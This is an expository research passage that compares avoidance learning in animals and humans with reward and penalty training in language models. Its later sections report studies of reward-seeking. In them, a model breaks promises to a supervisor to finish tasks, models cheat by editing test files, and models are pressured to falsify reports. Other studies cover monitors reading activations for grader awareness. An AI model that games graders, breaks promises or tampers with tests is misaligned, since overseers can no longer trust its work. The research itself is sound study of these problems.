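Sears and colleagues used the outcome tests to look for the two systems in the brain. Experiments with food had linked goal-directed actions to the posterior dorsomedial striatum, toward the middle and back of the dorsal striatum, and habits to the dorsolateral striatum, toward its outer side. The researchers gave neurons in these regions an artificial receptor that let a drug suppress their activity, then tested the rats with and without the drug.

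| Training | Region suppressed | Safety tone | Effect on avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Posterior dorsomedial | Still safe | Less avoidance |
| 5 days | Dorsolateral | Still safe | No change |
| 20 days | Posterior dorsomedial | Still safe | No change |
| 20 days | Dorsolateral | Still safe | No change |
| 20 days | Dorsolateral | Paired with shock | Less avoidance |

After 5 days of training, avoidance depended on the dorsomedial region. After 20 days, suppressing either region alone made no difference as long as the tone was still safe. The last row of the table suggests that overtrained avoidance still needed one of the two regions, but either was enough.

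After 20 days of training, a rat whose dorsolateral striatum is suppressed can no longer cross out of habit, but it can still choose to cross because it expects safety. If the experimenters have also paired the tone with shock, the rat has less reason to cross, so it avoids less. An overtrained rat with an active dorsolateral striatum keeps crossing even after this pairing, because it can still act out of habit.

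This may also explain why blocking D2 receptors in the dorsolateral striatum did not disrupt a trained avoidance response. The blockade may have disrupted a habit, but the rats' goal-directed system could have kept them avoiding. An experimenter may have to weaken both systems to show that a habit depends on this region.

Some males without the artificial receptor moved less and had difficulty breathing for 10 to 20 minutes after an injection of the drug, and testing began within that period. But a general effect on movement would not easily explain why avoidance fell in only two of the five conditions in the table.

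Sears and colleagues also found a sign of habit in the rats' timing. Well-trained rats crossed about five seconds after the noise began. With further training, this average changed little, but their times became more consistent. Goal-directed responses can also become more consistent with practice, so the timing is useful mainly as support for the other results.

### The disconnected electrode

Human experiments can use instructions instead of morphine. In the usual task, one picture warns of a shock to the left wrist and another of a shock to the right. Participants prevent each shock by pressing a pedal with the foot on the same side. After training, the experimenter disconnects the electrode from one wrist and tells the participant that this wrist can no longer be shocked. Someone acting to prevent shock should stop pressing the pedal for that wrist but keep using the other.

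Gillan and colleagues (2014), in *Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, gave this task to 25 patients and 25 comparison participants. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports that after three trials with each warning picture, the patients adjusted as well as the comparison participants when one shock became impossible, but after another 30 trials with each picture, the patients made more unnecessary responses than the comparison group.

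Greater fear did not seem to explain the difference. Ball and Gunaydin report that the patients avoided more even though their skin conductance did not differ from the comparison group's. They take this, together with the effect of training, as a sign that the avoidance was partly habitual. The patients had also adjusted normally after brief training, which is evidence against a general failure to understand or believe the instructions.

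A larger experiment, *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2015), tested 37 patients and 33 comparison participants in a brain scanner. The patients again responded more than the comparison participants after the threat had gone. Their excessive responding was associated with greater activity in the caudate nucleus, part of the dorsal striatum.

Earlier work had linked the caudate to goal-directed behavior, so the experimenters suggested that the patients might have a problem with goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits. The pedal task cannot distinguish these possibilities by itself, because someone who is worse at overriding habits will make more unnecessary responses than another person whose habits are equally strong.

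### Patients with generalized anxiety disorder

Generalized anxiety disorder involves persistent worry that is hard to control, so patients might keep avoiding a threat after it has gone. *Threat reversal learning and avoidance habits in generalised anxiety disorder* (Roberts, Apergis-Schoute and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the same kind of pedal task. Participants trained for 40 trials with each warning picture. The experimenters then disconnected the left electrode and told participants that they no longer needed to respond to its picture.

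Most of the 53 participants with usable data stopped responding, but 9 patients and 5 comparison participants continued. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the average number of unnecessary responses was similar, at 1.50 for patients and 1.64 for the comparison group. The same patients had shown stronger skin reactions than the comparison group in a separate test of fear learning, but they were not clearly more likely to keep responding.

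Skin conductance during the avoidance task was probably too insensitive to rule out a little fear in people who kept pressing. It averaged 0.078 for the picture that still warned of shock, 0.079 for the one that no longer did and 0.075 for a picture that had always been safe. The measure did not reliably distinguish a real threat from none, perhaps because participants were confident that they could prevent the remaining shock.

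### Unpleasant sounds online

*Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* reports a much larger online experiment in which people avoided a scream or the sound of metal scraping on slate. Each sound had its own visual cue, and a third cue meant silence. When a cue appeared on one side of the screen, participants had one second to press the key for that side and prevent the sound. After training, the experimenters reduced one sound to 15 percent of its volume. They then tested responses to all three cues with the sounds switched off.

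Of the 443 people in the analysis, 206 (47 percent) still responded at least once to the cue for the quieter sound, after that sound had lost most of its unpleasantness. This does not show that nearly half had a habit, because a single press put someone in this group, and people pressing quickly make mistakes.

People responded much less to the cue for the quieter sound than to the cue for the loud one, so most of their avoidance depended on the outcome. They responded slightly more to the cue for the quieter sound than to the cue for silence. Only this extra responding could reflect a habit of avoidance, since accidental or indiscriminate pressing should occur with both of those cues.

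Even the extra presses may have had a purpose, since people who preferred silence still had some reason to avoid a scream played at 15 percent volume. However, how much people responded did not depend on how unpleasant they found the sounds or how well they knew which cue went with which sound. People who responded more did report a stronger urge to respond, but the correlation was only 0.28, and they gave these ratings after the test. The experiment also had no test after brief training, so it cannot show that practice created the habit.

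### Habit, caution or an easy response

The pedal task depends on participants believing what the experimenter tells them, and people who have just received shocks in a psychology laboratory may not. Because pressing the pedal is so easy, even a slight suspicion that the disconnected electrode still works could justify it.

*Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) argues that unnecessary responding does have a downside in this task, because people have to keep an obsolete rule in mind and make extra movements. That may deter someone who is certain the electrode is dead, but probably not someone with even a small doubt. Ball and Gunaydin also name the lack of a downside as a possible reason avoidance persists after fear has extinguished.

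Asking people afterward does not settle why they kept pressing. Roberts and colleagues found that some anxious patients tended to give more elaborate reasons for continuing. The patients may have pressed for those reasons, or they may have pressed automatically and tried to make sense of it later. Caution would be a poor explanation if people rated a shock as impossible just before they could respond and still pressed when each press cost them money.

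Comparing short and long training helps to separate habit from a general tendency to play safe. Someone who keeps pressing because they distrust the experimenter should do so after 3 trials as well as after 33. The patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder pressed more than the comparison group only after longer training, which suggests habit. But longer training also gave them more experience of danger, which might have made them slower to accept that one of the shocks had gone.

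*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports failed attempts to induce avoidance habits using both shock and loud noise. Extra practice at avoiding them did not reliably make people less sensitive to the removal of the threat. This weakens the case that overtraining causes the unnecessary responses in the pedal task.

Human avoidance might still become a habit with more training than the pedal experiments provided. People in those experiments typically trained for 30 or 40 trials with each warning picture. In the shuttle box, rats trained for 150 trials still behaved in a goal-directed way, while rats trained for 600 had formed a habit. Someone who has checked the same lock every night for ten years has checked it more than 3,600 times. A laboratory session may be too short to produce a comparable habit, particularly when an experimenter interrupts it to announce that the situation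 has changed.

Results from patients also depend on the task. *Motivation and value influences in the relative balance of goal-directed and habitual behaviours in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2015) used pairs of linked choices to estimate whether people repeated whatever had recently worked or used their knowledge of where each choice led. Patients relied more on habit when they could win money, but not when they were trying to avoid losing it. Losing money may be less compelling than a shock, and the task measured early learning, before overtraining could have much effect. Still, the finding makes it harder to argue that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder form avoidance habits more readily in general.

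A better test in humans might be to change the value of a safety signal, which Fisher and Urcelay have shown can reward avoidance in people. An experimenter could pair the signal with something unpleasant after short or long training, then see whether people still made the response that had produced it. Participants would not have to believe an announcement that the danger had passed, but they might still respond because they expected the original harm if they did nothing.

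## What could play the part of fear in an AI system

Suppose a developer trains a coding assistant not to delete files without permission by giving it a negative reward each time it does. The assistant soon learns to ask first. If it still asks after the developer has dropped the penalty, it resembles Solomon and Wynne's dogs, which kept jumping after their last shock. But the dogs were puzzling partly because most of them also seemed to have lost their fear, and it is not obvious what in the assistant would correspond to that fear.

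The assistant is a language model, a neural network that writes text or computer commands a small piece at a time. Its output depends on the text it receives and on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a language model to predict human writing. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a grader scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In actor-critic terms, the language model is the actor, or policy.

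Saying that the signal behind the assistant's caution has disappeared could mean that the penalty has stopped, that a critic no longer predicts the penalty, or that nothing inside the model still responds to the prospect of the penalty.

### The penalty

The penalty is closer to the shock than to fear, because it comes from outside and follows the response. So an assistant that keeps asking after the penalty ends has done only what the dogs did when they kept avoiding after the experimenters turned off the shock.

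Even the comparison with shock is loose. A rat feels a shock and can notice when none comes, but a language model usually doesn't receive its score as input, so it can't detect that a penalty has ended. The training algorithm uses the score to change the weights, and a slightly different network produces the next response.

A penalty doesn't have to be a negative number. Many algorithms compare each response with the average for similar ones. If seven responses score 1 and an eighth scores 0, the zero makes the eighth response less likely, much as a negative score would.

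### A learned critic

In the actor-critic model, the critic plays the part of fear. Some methods of training language models have a critic and others don't. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the critic predicts how much reward the model will earn from the text so far, and the algorithm strengthens responses that earn more than predicted.

| Method | What it compares a response with | Learned critic? |
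|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimization (PPO) | The critic's prediction | Yes |
| Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) | The average of a group of responses to the same prompt | No |
| REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) | The average of the other responses in the group | No |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | A response that someone has marked as worse | No |

With GRPO, the assistant might answer the same request eight times. If it asks for permission in seven answers, which score 0, and deletes the files in the eighth, which scores −1, the average score is −0.125. Deleting the files scored 0.875 below average, and each request for permission scored 0.125 above it. The algorithm uses this average only for that group of responses and then discards it. The procedure therefore contains no learned expectation of a penalty that could later fade.

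In PPO, the critic can behave much like the dog's fear in the worked example. As the assistant learns to ask, penalties become rare and the critic stops predicting them, but the policy still gives asking a high probability.

Developers can also discard the critic after training, because the policy does not use it to produce responses. The critic may be a separate network or an extra output on the policy's own network, and in either case removing it does not change how the policy produces text. This resembles damaging a rat's amygdala and finding that the rat still performs the avoidance response. But the rat experiments were informative because avoidance might have depended on the amygdala, whereas PPO's design guarantees that the policy can run without its critic.

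A policy's preferences also reveal little about what a critic would predict. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, use a formula for an idealized policy that balances reward against keeping its choices varied:

log π(a) = (Q(a) − V)/τ

Here π(a) is the probability of an action, Q(a) is the action's value, V is the value of the situation, and τ sets how varied the choices are. V cancels out when we compare two actions in the same situation. With τ at 1, a policy asks permission 99.3 percent of the time whether asking is worth 0 and deleting is worth −5, or asking is worth 5 and deleting is worth 0. The behavior is identical even though only the first situation contains a threat.

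Designers can also build in a fear signal. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, trained an agent in a simulated street where a fatal mistake ended the episode without a negative reward. They gave the agent a memory of a few dangerous sequences of images. When the agent's recent views resembled one of these sequences, the memory generated a signal that discouraged it from going on. Because the fear comes from a known part of the system, an experimenter could switch that part off, continue training and see how long the avoidance lasted.

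### A representation inside the model

A language model trained without a critic might still compute a prediction of success or disapproval. Researchers look for such predictions in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They often subtract the average activations for one kind of text from the average for another, and treat the result as a direction that represents whatever distinguishes the two kinds of text.

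Xu and colleagues looked for something like a critic in a language model by training a small network to predict, from the model's activations, whether the model would solve a problem. Fewer than 1 percent of the activations were enough for a useful prediction. Other activations tracked how the chance of success changed from one paragraph to the next, which resembles a prediction error. Because the model may not use the predictions that researchers can extract from it, Xu and colleagues also tested the effect of disabling some of these activations. They describe the results as preliminary.

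Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, came closer to studying penalties. They built 300 conversations in which a player had to use scores of +1 and −1 to discover a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as including a dash. They then compared the activations of a small model, Qwen3-8B, just before and just after the text satisfied the rule. The resulting direction in the activations also distinguished correct computer code from corrupted code, so it seems to reflect how well a task is going.

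Next they used DPO to train ten models to avoid a particular word when choosing from a short list. The avoided word had the lowest internal value on the list in 21.9 percent of trials before training, about the rate expected by chance, and in 27.3 percent afterward. The change is small, but it shows that training against an output can lower a critic-like value inside a model even when the training method has no critic.

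Another of their tests partly resembles conditioned suppression, because it measures how a trained stimulus affects unrelated work. When Jiang and colleagues told such models to use the avoided word when naming parts of a program, the models wrote longer code with more comments. Pushing activations toward low value had a similar effect.

Fear of a warning signal, however, comes before the response, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured a word's value after the model had written it. In models trained to prefer a word, they found no comparable rise in value where the word appeared in the user's list. Artificially raising an option's value in the list did not make the model choose it more often. The direction may therefore reflect confidence in a response already under way more than an option's attraction or threat.

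*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) reports on language models trained in a maze made of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. Moving onto one emoji brought a reward and moving onto another brought a penalty. After training, the models' activations for punished moves lined up with those for negative emotions, and their activations for rewarded moves pointed in almost the opposite direction. Swapping the rewarded and punished emoji gave similar results, so the emoji themselves were not responsible.

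The same direction already had similar effects in models that had never seen the maze. But according to Han's summary, *How's it going?*, it tracked success in the maze only after maze training. This suggests that training linked the punished symbol to an existing representation of things going badly, much as conditioning links a tone to a fear the rat could already feel. The equivalent of extinction would break that link, but the general representation could remain, just as a rat that no longer fears a tone can still fear a cat.

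In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, then used its activations on the stories to find a direction for each emotion. They tested the directions on a prompt in which a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The direction for "terrified" was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, so it responded to the danger of the dose and not only to the user's cheerful words.

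These directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including other people's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting pattern of activity that amounted to the assistant's own mood, although the model can refer back to earlier text. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, a critique published in 2026, argues that emotion in animals also reorganizes attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and that Claude's representations do not. This objection matters less if the question is only whether some internal signal produces avoidance, but it is a reason not to assume that a direction labeled "afraid" does what fear does in a rat.

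A label can also mislead about what a direction represents. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers pushed a model's activations along a "pain" direction, and the model wrote about being guilty, stupid or worthless. The experiment also tested other directions, and none of its 160 completions contained words for physical pain.

To look for a counterpart of fading fear, researchers could measure a candidate representation just before the model responds, at several stages of penalty training. This would be easier than Kamin's experiment, which needed a separate group of rats for each stage. Researchers can save a copy of the model at each stage and test it without altering the others. They would also have to show that the representation influenced avoidance early in training. Further training may change that influence. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser,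 2026) found that artificially induced positive and negative states affected later choices mainly after direct preference optimization (DPO).

### Fixed weights and continued training

Developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while people are using it. If a model deletes files without asking with probability 0.001 in a certain situation, it will do so with the same probability after a million identical requests. The fixed weights are enough to explain this persistence, without fear, an expectation of safety or habit. Animals, by contrast, have a chance to learn on every trial.

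Persistence does need explaining if training continues after the penalty has gone. Suppose the assistant now works only with temporary files, and the developer gives it a reward of 1 for deleting them at once and 0 for asking. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explains how quickly a simple policy should adjust. The policy uses the softmax rule from the worked example of the dog. On average, each update changes the preference for an action in proportion to

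(probability of the action) × (its reward − the average reward).

If p is the probability of deleting, the average reward is also p. The push toward deleting is therefore p(1 − p), and the push away from asking is the same size.

At a probability of 0.5, the push is 0.25. At 0.001, it is 0.000999, or about 250 times smaller. The table shows how long the policy takes to reach a 50 percent chance of deleting if each update changes each preference by a tenth of the average push.

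| Starting chance of deleting | Initial push | Updates needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 67 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | about 540 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | about 5,070 |

When the probability of a deletion starts at 0.001, about nine-tenths of those updates go into raising it to 0.01, because the algorithm can learn only from responses that the model produces. At 0.001, a group of eight responses has a 0.8 percent chance of including a deletion. In the other groups, the model asks first in every response and always scores 0, so no response is above or below average and the algorithm learns nothing. Similarly, a dog that always jumps can't find out whether the shock would still come if it stayed.

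The exact ratio depends on the method. GRPO usually divides each score's distance from the average by the spread of scores in the group, which gives a rare success more weight. This reduces the initial ratio from 250 to about 176 with groups of eight, and to about 16 with very large groups.

If the developer ends the penalty so that deleting and asking earn the same reward, the push is zero whatever the probability of deleting, and the assistant goes on asking. If asking earns 0.05 less because it wastes a little time, the push is a twentieth of that in the table, and raising the probability of deleting from 0.001 to 50 percent takes about 100,000 updates. The effort of jumping plays the same role for the dog.

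Continued training can even strengthen the old response. Suppose the assistant asks first 60 percent of the time, deletes at once 10 percent of the time and fails the task otherwise. Completing the task either way now gets a reward of 1, and failing gets 0, so the average reward is 0.7. The push toward each response is its frequency times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for asking and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for deleting. Asking's lead over deleting grows because asking was already more common, even though the developer no longer prefers it. Geodesic calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" and cautions that its simple models do not prove that it happens in language models.

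The same calculation applies to an action that is rare because human writing seldom contains it, so none of this depends on the penalty leaving a lasting mark. The original penalty would also have needed about 5,000 updates to bring deletion down from 50 percent to 0.001. To show that penalties make avoidance especially durable, an experimenter would have to compare a penalized action with an equally rare unpenalized one.

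In a real language model, the same weights affect many behaviors, so training aimed at other behaviors can also change avoidance. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies such side effects with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simulations, a trait spread when it tended to accompany high-quality actions and declined when it tended to accompany poor ones. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the strength of selection is again p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between responses with and without it. The assistant might therefore stop asking because its requests happen to accompany poor code. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring such pressures during training.

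### Does the model act on predictions of reward?

The calculation gives the probability of an action, but doesn't describe the process inside the model that selects it. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes a model pursue reward.

According to shard theory, which the AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behavior, so training produces many tendencies, or "shards", that become active in different contexts. The assistant might acquire a tendency to ask before it deletes anything, without representing the penalty that produced this tendency.

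Turner points out that people do not automatically come to want whatever would reward them most. Someone can refuse a drug because they know it would be intensely pleasurable, and so never have the experience that would make them crave it. Mathematical guarantees that reinforcement learning will find the most rewarding behavior typically assume that the learner keeps trying every action, but this person never tries the drug. A critic can reply that evolution and culture also shape what people want, so people are weak evidence about a system trained heavily on reward.

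On the other view, a capable model learns to predict what its grader will reward and chooses its actions accordingly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes several versions of such a model, including one that seeks a higher reward in the current training episode. According to *Physics of RL*, a trick that works in one training task is reinforced only there, whereas reasoning about the grader could help in thousands of tasks and be reinforced in all of them. Varied training should therefore favor reward-seeking, as long as it improves scores and carries over well from task to task. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be to favor it.

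The article concedes that a model can score well without any concept of reward. In the extreme case, it could memorize a good action for every training situation. One reader noted that arithmetic is also useful across tasks, so such usefulness does not by itself favor reasoning about reward.

The two views lead to different predictions about what the assistant will do if it gets convincing evidence that the grader has stopped penalizing deletion. An assistant that asks only to avoid the penalty should stop at once, without further training, if asking has any downside. One with a tendency to ask before deleting should keep asking. This resembles the difference between a goal-directed action and a habit, but in shard theory a shard need not be a habit. The assistant might ask because it predicts that the user could lose something valuable. It would then keep asking after the penalty ended,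 but stop if it knew the files were worthless copies.

The shock both trains the rat's response and is the harm that the response prevents, whereas the assistant is trained by a penalty and the harm is the loss of files. An experimenter therefore has to revalue the penalty and the loss of files separately. The developer may have wanted the assistant to keep responding this way after the penalty stopped mattering. Direct tests of reward-seeking have so far given mixed results. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found signs of it in versions of an OpenAI model, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

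### Differences from the animal experiments

Most penalties used in training language models teach passive avoidance. Developers penalize insults, dangerous instructions or invented facts, and the model can avoid the penalty by writing anything else. The classic experiments on persistence trained active avoidance, so their results may not carry over. Training an assistant to ask before deleting something is closer to the shuttle box experiments, because the assistant must take a specific action to prevent the penalty.

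The distinction between passive and active avoidance is less sharp for a language model than for a rat. A rat can stay still, but a model has to produce some output, so making one response less likely makes others more likely. If training also rewards a standard refusal, the model learns an active response along with the passive one.

Developers can also tell a language model that the rules have changed, just as experimenters told people that an electrode was no longer connected. If the model changes its behavior immediately, its avoidance depended at least partly on the description of the situation in its text. If it doesn't, the avoidance may be a habit, or developers may have trained the model to ignore such claims because users often invent permission to get around its restrictions. Before concluding that the avoidance is a habit, an experimenter would need to check that the model accepts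 equally credible announcements about rules it was never penalized for breaking.

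## What experiments on AI systems show so far

The closest AI counterpart of the shuttle-box experiments would be to train a model with a penalty, remove the penalty, continue training, and see whether the avoidance outlasts whatever inside the model predicted the penalty. The main experiments from 2026 do not test this directly. They study reward, and test whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes will earn a reward, or on an internal representation that researchers can suppress. The results are still relevant to penalties, because a grader that rewards one response in effect penalizes the others.

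### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Suppose a grader rewards honest answers. A model that answers honestly because its developer wants honesty will behave just like one that does so for the score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed the grader wanted. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior then changes. ("Belief" here means information that affects what the model writes, and implies nothing about experience.)

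The simplest method is to state the grader's preference in the prompt, and sometimes this is enough. In Højmark and colleagues' shorter *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number while a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. But capable models may recognize such a prompt as a test. One model appeared indifferent to the grader because it sided with users against it, but the model had reasoned that graders would reward it for doing so.

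Højmark and colleagues trained the models on sets of invented documents. Each set contained about 4,600 articles, memos, textbooks and other texts, all written as if a certain claim were true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how an AI system responded, so the models could not learn the response by imitation.

A single belief would still be ambiguous. If the documents say that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) to ordinary loops, and the model starts writing comprehensions, it may be seeking reward. It may also have inferred that users want comprehensions too. To rule this out, the experimenters set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

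grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them).

If the first copy writes comprehensions in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. Both copies read the same amount about comprehensions and loops, so familiarity alone can't explain the difference. The experimenters repeated the comparison with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law in place of users. They also repeated it with two other style choices, single or double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors.

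To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its preference only weakly, and that the original model already favored the grader. That is plausible, but it would mean the size of a gap depends on the original model's preferences as well as on the later training.

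### Four stages of one training run

The main experiment used four saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run aimed at capability, with no safety training. For each stage, the experimenters trained 36 models on the documents, one for each combination of three choices of style, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. They tested these models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

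Averaged over all the tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the earliest training stage to the latest, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between other parties changed comparatively little, so further training had not simply made the model readier to act on anything it had read. The increase in the grader's favor was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and smaller and less certain on the other two.

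A second experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its coding task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, as a share of about 300 attempts.

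| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model's belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

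The late model was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it read any documents. That rate barely changed when the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, but the promise-breaking nearly stopped when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. At the early stage, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty.

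Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research had trained on coding problems until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned less from the training. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

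The evidence from o3 comes from a single training run. Like 300 trials with one rat, 300 attempts by one model measure that model precisely but don't show how another run would turn out. Højmark and colleagues also examined whether the later copies of o3 had learned the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explanation could account for the change.

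vigji tried the same method on Olmo 3, whose makers have published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This could mean that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking. It could also mean that the documents failed to take hold, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise theirs many times and warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret. Sears and colleagues had a similar problem with female rats, which kept avoiding because they feared the revalued tone only in another chamber. Researchers can guard against it by checking that a model brings up the new information during the task itself, and not only when someone asks about it.

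### How far this resembles outcome revaluation

The experiment follows the main steps of outcome revaluation. The experimenters changed the model's information about an outcome without letting it practice the response, then tested the response without any reward that could retrain it. The late copy of o3 had an established tendency to break its promise, but this tendency largely disappeared after the model learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A habit in Dickinson's sense should have continued despite the new information.

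The models became more sensitive to the grader as training went on, whereas Sears and colleagues found that male rats ignored a change in the value of the safety signal after 600 trials. The kind of training may explain the difference. The rats made one response to one noise, and Dickinson thought that habits form when an animal no longer experiences what happens if it behaves differently. Reinforcement learning for a model like o3 covers many tasks, and the response that scores well changes from one task to the next.

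The resemblance is limited. The documents changed which response would earn a reward, but not the value of the reward. This is closer to disconnecting an electrode and telling the participant than to shocking a rat under morphine. The style choices also had not been learned through a penalty. The style experiments show that o3 applies a new belief about the grader to a new choice, not that it gives up an old avoidance response.

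The documents also work by changing the same weights that produce the model's behavior. Comparing two copies trained on opposite claims controls for many side effects, but Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the retrained models with the originals on unrelated tasks. Most importantly, the grader gap measures only behavior. It can help distinguish an expectation from a habit, but it can't reveal a signal that stays active inside the model regardless of what the model believes.

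The results suggest that whether the coding assistant keeps asking before it deletes files may depend on how much it has learned to track its grader. If it resembles the late copy of o3, it may stop asking once it learns that the penalty is gone, whereas an assistant like the early copy may learn this and still ask about as often as before.

### Why varied training might matter

A theory from December 2026 suggests why o3 might have become more reward-seeking. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, described mathematically the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They predict that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

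A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10,000 updates. If the developer uses them all on one task, all 10,000 can reinforce a trick that works only in that task. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 tasks, only 100 can reinforce each such trick. But suppose half of what the model learns about satisfying the grader in one task carries over to every other task. The strategy of satisfying the grader then gets the equivalent of 100 + 0.5 × 9,900 = 5,050 updates in each task, about 50 times as many as a trick that works only there.

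In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking multiplied the variety of training needed for it to become dominant by roughly the same factor. The simulations assume that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not help a model that reasons about reward, an assumption the article describes as unrealistic.

Seeking reward, asking before any irreversible step, and trying to find out what the user wants all work across many tasks. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect varied training to produce general strategies, but it does not settle whether the assistant will ask to avoid the penalty or to protect the user's files. By extension, it suggests that a penalty confined to one repetitive task is more likely to leave a habit than the same penalty spread over hundreds of tasks.

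### Suppressing a signal inside the model

To show whether behavior needs a particular internal signal, researchers have to interfere with that signal, not just change a belief. Poremba and Gabriel did this in rabbits by silencing the amygdala. In a language model, researchers can do it by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations or subtracting one while the model runs.

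The most relevant result comes from Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Fable 5, summarized by Højmark and colleagues. The model's activations differed between training tasks that were easy to cheat on and tasks that were not. This difference grew over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When researchers steered against the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward.

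This is evidence that trained behavior can depend on a signal that is still active inside the model. The signal grew stronger with training, whereas fear in Kamin's rats rose and then fell. But the signal represented a grader, not a penalty. Lower reward alone would not show that the model had been working for reward, because subtracting a direction can make a model worse at its task in general, much as a drug can make a rat too sluggish to cross a shuttle box. The natural comparison is an equally strong change in an unrelated direction.

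A signal of this kind need not appear in the model's written reasoning, just as a dog can look calm as it jumps. Højmark and colleagues also cite a monitor that read the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. It found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

Researchers would also need to track a signal through training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* did this for internal features that a separate network had extracted from a model's activations. Over 20 steps of training on school math problems, a feature's initial correlation with reward helped predict whether it would become more or less common, and the Price equation accurately accounted for the changes. However, the experiment kept each response's score for a feature fixed, so it could detect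 changes in which responses the model produced, but not changes in the model's internal reaction to the same text. Fading fear would be a change in internal reaction, so a study of penalties would have to measure activations again in each saved copy of the model.

Refusals in language models can be easy to remove, which counts against the idea that training always makes avoidance strongly persistent.

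### A proposal for a direct test

A direct test could combine these methods. Researchers would train the coding assistant with a penalty for deleting files without permission, saving copies of it during training. They would repeat this from several random starting points, because each training run counts as only one subject. They would end the penalty while the assistants still deleted files on about 5 percent of occasions, so that the assistants could learn from some deletions in later training.

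The next step is to find an internal predictor of the penalty, a direction in the activations just before the assistant acts that distinguishes situations where deletion is penalized from those where it isn't. Some of the situations without a penalty should also involve deletion, such as clearing a folder that the user has marked as temporary, because otherwise the direction might represent only deletion. Suppressing the predictor in an early copy of the assistant should make it ask less often, while suppressing an unrelated direction should not. If this check fails, the researchers have not found a counterpart to fear, and later tests of the same direction would mean little.

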